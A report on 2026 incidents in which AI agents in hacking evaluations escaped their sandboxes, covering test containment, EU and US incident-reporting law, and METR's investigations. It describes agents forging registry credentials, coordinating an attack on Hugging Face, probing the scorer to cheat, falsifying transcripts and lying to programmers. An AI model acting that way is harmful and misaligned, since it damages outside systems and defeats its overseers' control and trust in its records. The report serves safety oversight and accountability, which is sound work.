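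Faulty tasks do more lasting damage in training, because a model can learn from them that cheating is rewarded. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and restored them only after they were repaired. Some bad environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

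To see what models learn from such environments, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that badly designed tasks can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic does not claim that they are the only cause. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of an escape long before it builds the test environment.

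Testers also need to choose fictional names that avoid another collision like the one in Irregular's test. A tester who finds a reserved ending such as ".test" too artificial can register an ordinary domain and point it at their own server. If an agent gets onto the internet and tries the name, it will reach the tester's server, which can raise an alarm.

AISI's worst run began when an invented project name matched a real one on GitHub, so testers should search for invented project, package and personal names as well as domains. These checks reduce the risk of a collision, but testers still need isolation because they cannot register every possible match.

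### What isolation costs

The rebuilding has slowed research. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. In the spring, before the incidents, Anthropic had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

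The restrictions will continue to slow some research. Package snapshots go out of date, and a researcher who needs a missing package has to wait for the next import. Staff also have to spend time approving live access case by case. These delays seem acceptable for hacking tests with safeguards removed, where a failure can harm strangers. They are harder to justify for ordinary research on weaker models, so it makes sense that OpenAI reserves its strictest rules for high-risk and untrusted workloads.

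An isolated test may underestimate a model, which is why AISI allowed live access. If an isolated agent fails, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacked the skill or the material it needed.

Open internet access can inflate scores by letting agents look up answers. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Isolation stops agents from looking up answers online, which makes part of the score more trustworthy but the conditions less realistic.

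Testers can reduce the loss by stocking the sandbox with common hacking tools, manuals and stored web pages, as long as someone has removed the solutions. To estimate how much is still missing, they could run an older, less dangerous model on the same tasks with and without limited live internet access. If the model scores much higher with access, the sandbox probably lacks something important. A small difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a stronger model might make better use of the internet.

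Monitoring also affects the score. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 60, and has the other 10 ended by a monitor. Counting those 10 as failures gives a score of 30%, but the model might have solved them by permitted means if it had continued, so its ability could be as high as 40%. Testers should publish both figures to show how much the lower score might understate the model's ability.

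Using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products looks like an easier remedy. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this could cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler, generic prompts it uses to test research models. OpenAI does not give the original rate, and it refers to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the Codex harness in another. The system prompts for Codex, its coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

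A capability test cannot simply adopt this set-up, because a criminal who steals the model or finds a way around its instructions will not keep a prompt that discourages harm. The prompt might also make the model do less of the hacking task than it can, and the tester would then underestimate its ability. A hundredfold reduction in attacks is also not a substitute for containment. If agents attacked the infrastructure in 2% of 17,960 runs, a reduction of that size would still leave about four attacks, and OpenAI's September escape needed only one agent.

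Testers can still use parts of the set-up. They can instruct the model to leave other systems alone without requiring it to try less hard against its assigned target. They could also adapt the second model that reviews risky actions in Codex, so that it allows attacks on the target and blocks attacks on everything else.

The tester would then have to run a sample of solvable tasks with and without these additions, in the most isolated environment available, to check that the additions do not change the score. A separate test with the full commercial set-up would show how the released product is likely to behave. A developer needs both results before deciding which safeguards a model requires.

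## Duties to report and powers to inspect in the EU and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of their new controls themselves. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain little about how to build a test environment. They mainly require developers to assess the risks of their strongest models, publish how they manage those risks and report certain incidents. In July 2026, only the AI Act and California's law were in force.

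### Who must report what, and to whom

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois copied its main definitions. The table draws on the statutes as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

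| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California |
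| Reportable incident | Serious harm of the kinds listed in the Act; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition |
| Deadline | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
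| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; published frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Internal models | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

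All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority such as the police. The states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers must also report.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets the deadlines for reporting. A developer that signs the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI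 and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The American definition is much narrower. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
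- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to the other two.

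The state laws cover a model from the start of its training, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. Their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Giving a model to an outside tester does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger the report that developers must publish when they deploy a new model. But developers must report incidents whether or not they have deployed the model, including when a vendor runs the test. A vendor such as Irregular has no reporting duty of its own under these laws unless it also trains frontier models.

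### Hugging Face under the state definition

In the July intrusion, a model evaded its developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is the conduct California's legislature had in mind. But the first and third kinds of incident require death or injury, and nobody has reported either.

The second kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. On the most natural reading, the 50 casualties or the $1 billion in damage must actually have occurred. SB 53 counts intangible property, so damage to data could contribute to the total, but a fall in a company's share value does not. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and no published estimate puts the cost of that near $1 billion. The threshold would be almost meaningless if any harm from an uncontrolled cyberattack counted, however small, though one could argue for that reading.

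Only the fourth kind leaves real doubt. OpenAI's agents got an administrator token from a registry that did not properly check signatures, much like showing a guard a false pass. They also stored a false container image under a trusted name. These look like deceptive techniques used against OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents deceived software, not the company, and that their written reasoning was very explicit about what they were doing.

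The definition also excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, so the exclusion probably does not cover an attack on OpenAI's own registry. The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in is good evidence of such an increase, because the agents gained administrator rights in several clusters of a company whose software many others download, but the law does not define how large the increase must be.

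A report to California was therefore arguably due, though OpenAI could defend a decision not to file one. If the takeover of the registry was the incident, the deadline was 20 July, 15 days after its discovery on 5 July. If OpenAI discovered the incident only when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, the deadline was 4 August. The public disclosure of 21 July did not replace a report to the Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

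The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July, so neither state could have required a report. Their wording would raise the same doubts, with much less time to resolve them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law. Counted from 5 July, the limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Even an early report would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. Officials may pass reports on to other government bodies, but none of the three laws requires anyone to warn the company whose systems are at risk.

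### A few hundred rows in a vendor's test

In Irregular's misconfigured test, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database with several hundred rows of production data, took credentials and deleted records. California's law didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the threshold. The model also didn't deceive Anthropic to get online, since the connection was already open.

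The result would be the same under the other two state laws. In New York, a developer may also argue that another party was responsible for the harm, so Anthropic could have blamed Irregular in a dispute. The developer would still have to report any incident that qualified.

The fourth kind of incident covers only cases in which a model deceives its own developer. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 invented identities and lied to programmers for hours, but the definition excludes this because the programmers were strangers, not the model's developer.

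Developers still have other duties under SB 53 when an incident is not reportable. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also follow the safety framework they have published, which has to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that promised in its framework to isolate tests and then failed to do so could be fined, even if nobody was harmed. But this gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Vague promises are harder to make under New York's version, which requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

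### Whether the AI Act covers a model still being tested

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that was meant to stay closed does not fit this definition well.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute that the Act covers these incidents.

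The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, which it does not do when an agent breaks into a server. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble, which calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. That phrase suggests lawmakers wanted to hear about incidents during development, but a preamble can only guide the reading of the articles.

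The exemption also covers only the period before release, so a developer can't rely on it when testing a model that EU customers can already use.

If the Act applied, the Hugging Face intrusion could qualify as serious harm to property or as a breach of obligations that protect personal data, but it is uncertain whether the Act alone required a report. The code of practice is clearer because its five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so if testing falls within the code's scope, a report was probably due by 25 July.

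The vendor's test is harder to classify. Several hundred rows may not amount to serious harm to property, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether they contained personal data. The code covers only "serious" cybersecurity breaches but sets no threshold in rows or money. A cautious signatory would report a stolen credential and deleted records in a stranger's live database. Anthropic identified the case on 24 July, so the deadline would have been 29 July.

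The companies seem to have reported incidents as a precaution. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but did not specify which ones or when, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The consultant Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report.

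Both incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, as the enforcement powers were coming into effect, so a failure to report that one could be easier to punish.

### Notice to people whose data was exposed

Data-breach law applies whether a criminal or a test agent took the personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A company that processes data for a business customer must notify that customer of a breach without undue delay.

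Every American state has a breach law too, but these usually cover only specified information, such as a name with a social security number, or a login with its password. Since January 2026, businesses have generally had 30 days to notify affected Californians.

Duties to report a data breach normally fall on the company that held the data, not the one whose agent took it. Hugging Face therefore had to assess the breach of its own systems. The agents took credentials and read an internal database and metadata about users' searches. Some of this may count as personal data. The theft of benchmark answers would not require a breach notice, although a contract with the dataset's owner might require one.

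If the rows in the vendor's test held customers' names and health records, even a few hundred rows could require notice to every person listed. No privacy notice was needed if the rows held only product codes.

The affected company may not be able to find out by itself what the model read. The developer or vendor has the transcripts that show this, and Lowenstein Sandler observed that reviewing such records late affects both the decision about whether a breach occurred and the timing of notices. A company that first heard from Anthropic on 27 July would have had until 30 July to notify a European authority. To meet that deadline, it would have needed Anthropic's first message to include the relevant parts of the transcript.

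### Unauthorised access and the problem of intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident because it requires intent. The access was plainly unauthorised and the agents obtained information, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the access.

Criminal law applies to people and companies, and a company's intent normally comes from the people acting for it. A prosecutor could try to rely on the agents' reasoning, which records a plan to look for benchmark solutions on Hugging Face, but this would not normally establish OpenAI's intent. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack assigned targets, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue.

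The warning of 27 June is the strongest evidence against OpenAI. Its responders knew that agents were using the registry to get into the wider network, yet the run continued. But they were looking at OpenAI's own network, so this is better evidence that OpenAI was careless about the danger to others than that it intended to enter their computers. The case against Anthropic is weaker still, because Anthropic believed its models had no internet access. A developer that ignored another such warning would be in a worse position, especially if staff had deliberately avoided finding out where the agents had gone.

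The Act also allows victims to sue, and the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in can count towards the $5,000 loss that is usually required. But the victim still has to prove a violation, including intent, and the Act bars suits over negligently designed software. A negligence claim under state law does not require intent, but the victim would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care to contain its agents. Courts often limit such claims when the loss is purely financial, which could be a serious obstacle for a company whose main cost was staff time.

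EU law has a similar gap. Its directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right. They must also hold a company liable if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit. That rule would cover a testing company that failed to supervise an employee, but an AI agent is not a person who can commit the offence.

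### What the authorities have done

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

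The AI Office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the Act's panel of scientific experts, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and spoke about the incidents. On 14 October, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules.

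On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, asking how many had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A shorter reporting deadline cannot solve that problem. In the Australian Medicare case, a deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until almost two months after the break-in.

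The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only asked for information and was assessing the answers, although some reports called the requests an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To do so, the Commission would also have to show that the exemption for testing does not apply.

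The Commission has stronger powers than the three states. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a model's provider and fine the provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access that can extend to source code. Neither article mentions entering a test site, and both are directed at the model's provider. The Commission would therefore have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for a vendor's records, which is another reason for developers to secure a right to those records by contract.

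The state laws give officials reports and allow the attorney general to sue, but they create no power to inspect a test environment. Illinois comes closest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a first in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, which do not include a standard for containment.

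Congress has not passed a comparable law, so federal authorities have relied on more general powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide probe that includes both companies. Axios reported that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

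In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. A Senate inquiry can make documents and testimony public, but it cannot impose a fine. State authorities have also begun to act. Alabama, for example, has issued a subpoena.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The signatories include all four developers whose models got out through Irregular's environment. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but the FTC might still be able to act if a company misled consumers by claiming to follow it.

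### Binding or voluntary containment standards

Illinois politicians have made the broadest case for binding rules. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed SB 315 on 6 July, said states could set guardrails that benefit both industry and the public, and blamed special interests for Congress's failure to act, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them, the Daily Herald reported. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public.

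These arguments support regulating AI in general, and the resulting laws require disclosure rather than a particular kind of sandbox. The reporting duty that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed in Australia doesn't set a containment standard either. The 2026 incidents are a stronger argument for such a standard, because a developer saves money and time by running a poorly isolated test while strangers who never agreed to it bear much of the risk.

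The Trump administration and the companies that signed its accord have chosen voluntary commitments. Trump has made American dominance in AI a priority and accused the EU of using technology law to target American companies. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are also voluntary, and AISI wants to start with best practice and move to formal standards later.

Voluntary practice has a clear advantage over law because it can change quickly. OpenAI's test containers had no direct internet access in July, so they would have complied with a law that required only this, even though agents were already getting out. Detailed rules could also burden universities and small testers, or push public institutes to stop tests that governments need. This concern has already influenced legislation in California, where the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 confines its heaviest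 duties to large developers.

Voluntary controls were not enough before July. Irregular and Anthropic had good commercial reasons to keep the models offline, but neither ran a simple connection test. A binding rule could have required an independent person to approve OpenAI's restart of hacking tests on 7 July, though it would not have made anyone more skilled.

A law could set a few basic duties and leave the technical methods to guidance. For tests with safeguards removed, the tester would have to check for outside connections before every run, monitor the run live, and notify the owner of any system an agent enters. These duties would apply to vendors as well as developers, whether agents run in containers, micro VMs or something newer. Regulators could update the guidance without a new statute.

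The state laws already provide a way to make federal guidance enforceable. In all three states, officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer may choose to follow the designated document instead, and if it does, breaking the document's requirements violates state law. Illinois also requires the federal document to include comparable independent audits. This mechanism covers reporting, so the states would have to extend it to enforce federal guidance on containment in the same way.

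## Outside investigation of test incidents

No safety authority has yet used legal powers to establish what happened inside a developer's test environment. The outsiders who examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in did so at the company's invitation. METR and Redwood Research published the most detailed findings on 26 August 2026.

### The terms at OpenAI

METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra spent six days on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. They had planned only one two-day visit, at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer their questions and then to give them more complete data.

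OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

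METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the terms of the engagement and tell readers whether important information was missing. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report noted. One noted redaction limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had included more than a hundred.

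The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they could not put it back in the same situation with different evidence. Anthropic and AISI later did this with Mythos 5.

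The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not use this sample to estimate what share of agents took part. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. To check that this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

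### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group, so agents' individual judgement did little to stop them once they could communicate.

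METR also revised the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI and Hugging Face had said the agents were searching for benchmark solutions, but according to METR, they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. If METR is right, keeping solutions off public sites would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

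The investigation also found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off the rest. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs but does not know which. Hugging Face did not cut off the remaining agents until more than a day later, so it may have been lucky that the attack had already lost most of its coordinators.

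### Evidence that the agents could alter

Agents falsified small parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and METR could not rule out other alterations it had missed. Investigators can therefore rely on transcripts only if agents cannot change them.

The message board was even more exposed, because its contents were in the registry's own storage. On 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster running the registry, OpenAI made the copy that METR later examined. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages, since every attempt it saw to delete them had failed. But it had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

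Testers need to send records to a separate store as events happen. The store should accept new entries but block changes to old ones, and agents should not be able to reach its administrator account. The software that writes the records also has to run outside the sandbox, or the store will only preserve false entries. Investigators can then compare a transcript with network logs or the victim's records. In October, METR recommended treating the tools used to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure (METR, *Updates*).

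The investigators also had more evidence than they could read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts would take one reader more than thirty working years even if each had only one million. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation.

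METR reported that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. An investigator could reduce this risk by running an open-weight model from another developer on the company's own machines, much as Hugging Face did. That model would not be reviewing copies of itself, though it might make as many mistakes.

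### OpenAI's choice of scope

The chosen period excluded two of the most important events. Agents had been leaving one another messages and reaching the internet since May, and they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, six days after the period ended. The seven questions also left out the issues that matter most for preventing another attack: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

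Senator Richard Blumenthal accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability in a letter on 9 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, and gave it until 24 September to answer. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

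OpenAI told METR that it chose a period starting when a model first gained administrator access to the registry and ending with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for a study of that attack, and OpenAI provided much more data when the investigators asked for it. But the explanation does not justify leaving 19 July without a separate outside report.

METR disclosed that it relies on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. It also said it understood this incident less well than simpler ones that people could investigate by hand. Readers can reasonably trust the figures for the message board, which the investigators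 checked in several ways. If the report doesn't cover a subject, that is not evidence that OpenAI handled it well.

### METR's proposal and the air-accident model

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for much deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explained that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents seriously violate human intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, an investigation of the worst cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

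An investigation would first establish what happened, including how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. To find the cause, investigators would search the training data for similar behaviour, check whether particular training runs had rewarded it, and run the models in similar situations to see when it recurred. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also retrain a model without some of the suspect data and compare the results. If the behaviour disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence of a cause than the model's own explanation.

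METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind. It answered most of the proposal's questions about what had happened, but lacked both the time and the access to look for causes in training.

Air-accident investigation is the usual model for proposals to have outsiders investigate test incidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates crashes to prevent future ones, and other bodies decide on punishment and compensation.

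| | American air accidents | METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses and take custody of wreckage | OpenAI decided which records to provide |
| Control of publication | The NTSB decides what to conclude and publishes its findings | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Protection for those who report | NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and aviation regulators waive many penalties for unintentional violations | OpenAI let nine researchers speak with the investigators |
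| Funding | Congress | Donations to METR, plus free use of OpenAI's models |

The power to compel evidence is the most important difference. After a crash, investigators can examine the aircraft without its manufacturer's consent. In an AI incident, the developer holds the model, the transcripts and the training data, and the victim sees only what reached its own systems. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but they work under its direction. An AI investigator with similar powers could have extended the inquiry to 19 July without waiting for an invitation, and could have had the research model run in a sealed environment. OpenAI had a good safety reason to lock that model away, but while it is locked away, no one can study it to find out why it behaved as it did.

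Congress can issue subpoenas, though it has mostly asked questions so far. Senator Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions in his inquiry, with answers due on 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Legislators also lack the staff to analyse a thousand long transcripts. The experts quoted by Common Dreams therefore want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR.

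Aviation's practice of publishing findings is harder to copy. Details of an AI attack might help someone repeat it, and details of training may help a competitor, whereas a description of a broken engine part rarely helps anyone cause a crash. Some redaction is therefore necessary, and it would be more credible if someone other than the company under investigation had the final say on what to redact.

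Protection has to cover companies as well as their staff. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts can still be used in court, so an airline risks less by being candid. OpenAI had no such assurance when it opened its records, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena within weeks. A similar rule for AI would ease METR's worry about discouraging companies, but it should still let victims obtain the facts they need to claim compensation. Employees also need protection, because a researcher may not speak freely about an employer's mistakes if the employer can find out who talked. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers, and METR has proposed private interviews with staff.

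METR's funding looks fairly secure. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and it takes no fees from the companies it assesses. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted that AI companies give it access and free model use. METR could pay to use the models, but it could not do this work without access. Public money would not remove that dependence unless it came with a legal right of access.

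### The review of Anthropic's incidents

On 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents in which its models entered real companies' systems. The terms are broader than OpenAI's in some respects. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed.

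Anthropic had already found the fourth incident while preparing for the review. The company has also published the full transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of that run without an invitation or a confidentiality agreement.

If the eight weeks started with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR published a large report on Anthropic the next day, but it was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* made clear that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by then.

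### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigator who arrives after an incident depends on whatever records the company kept. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for a longer period, could notice a poor test set-up before an agent escapes. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

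Anthropic began to follow through on 15 October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

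These terms are much better than the ones METR worked under before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the negotiations.

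Only METR has this level of access. In Anthropic's lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working at that level on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive more information and could publish without permission. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

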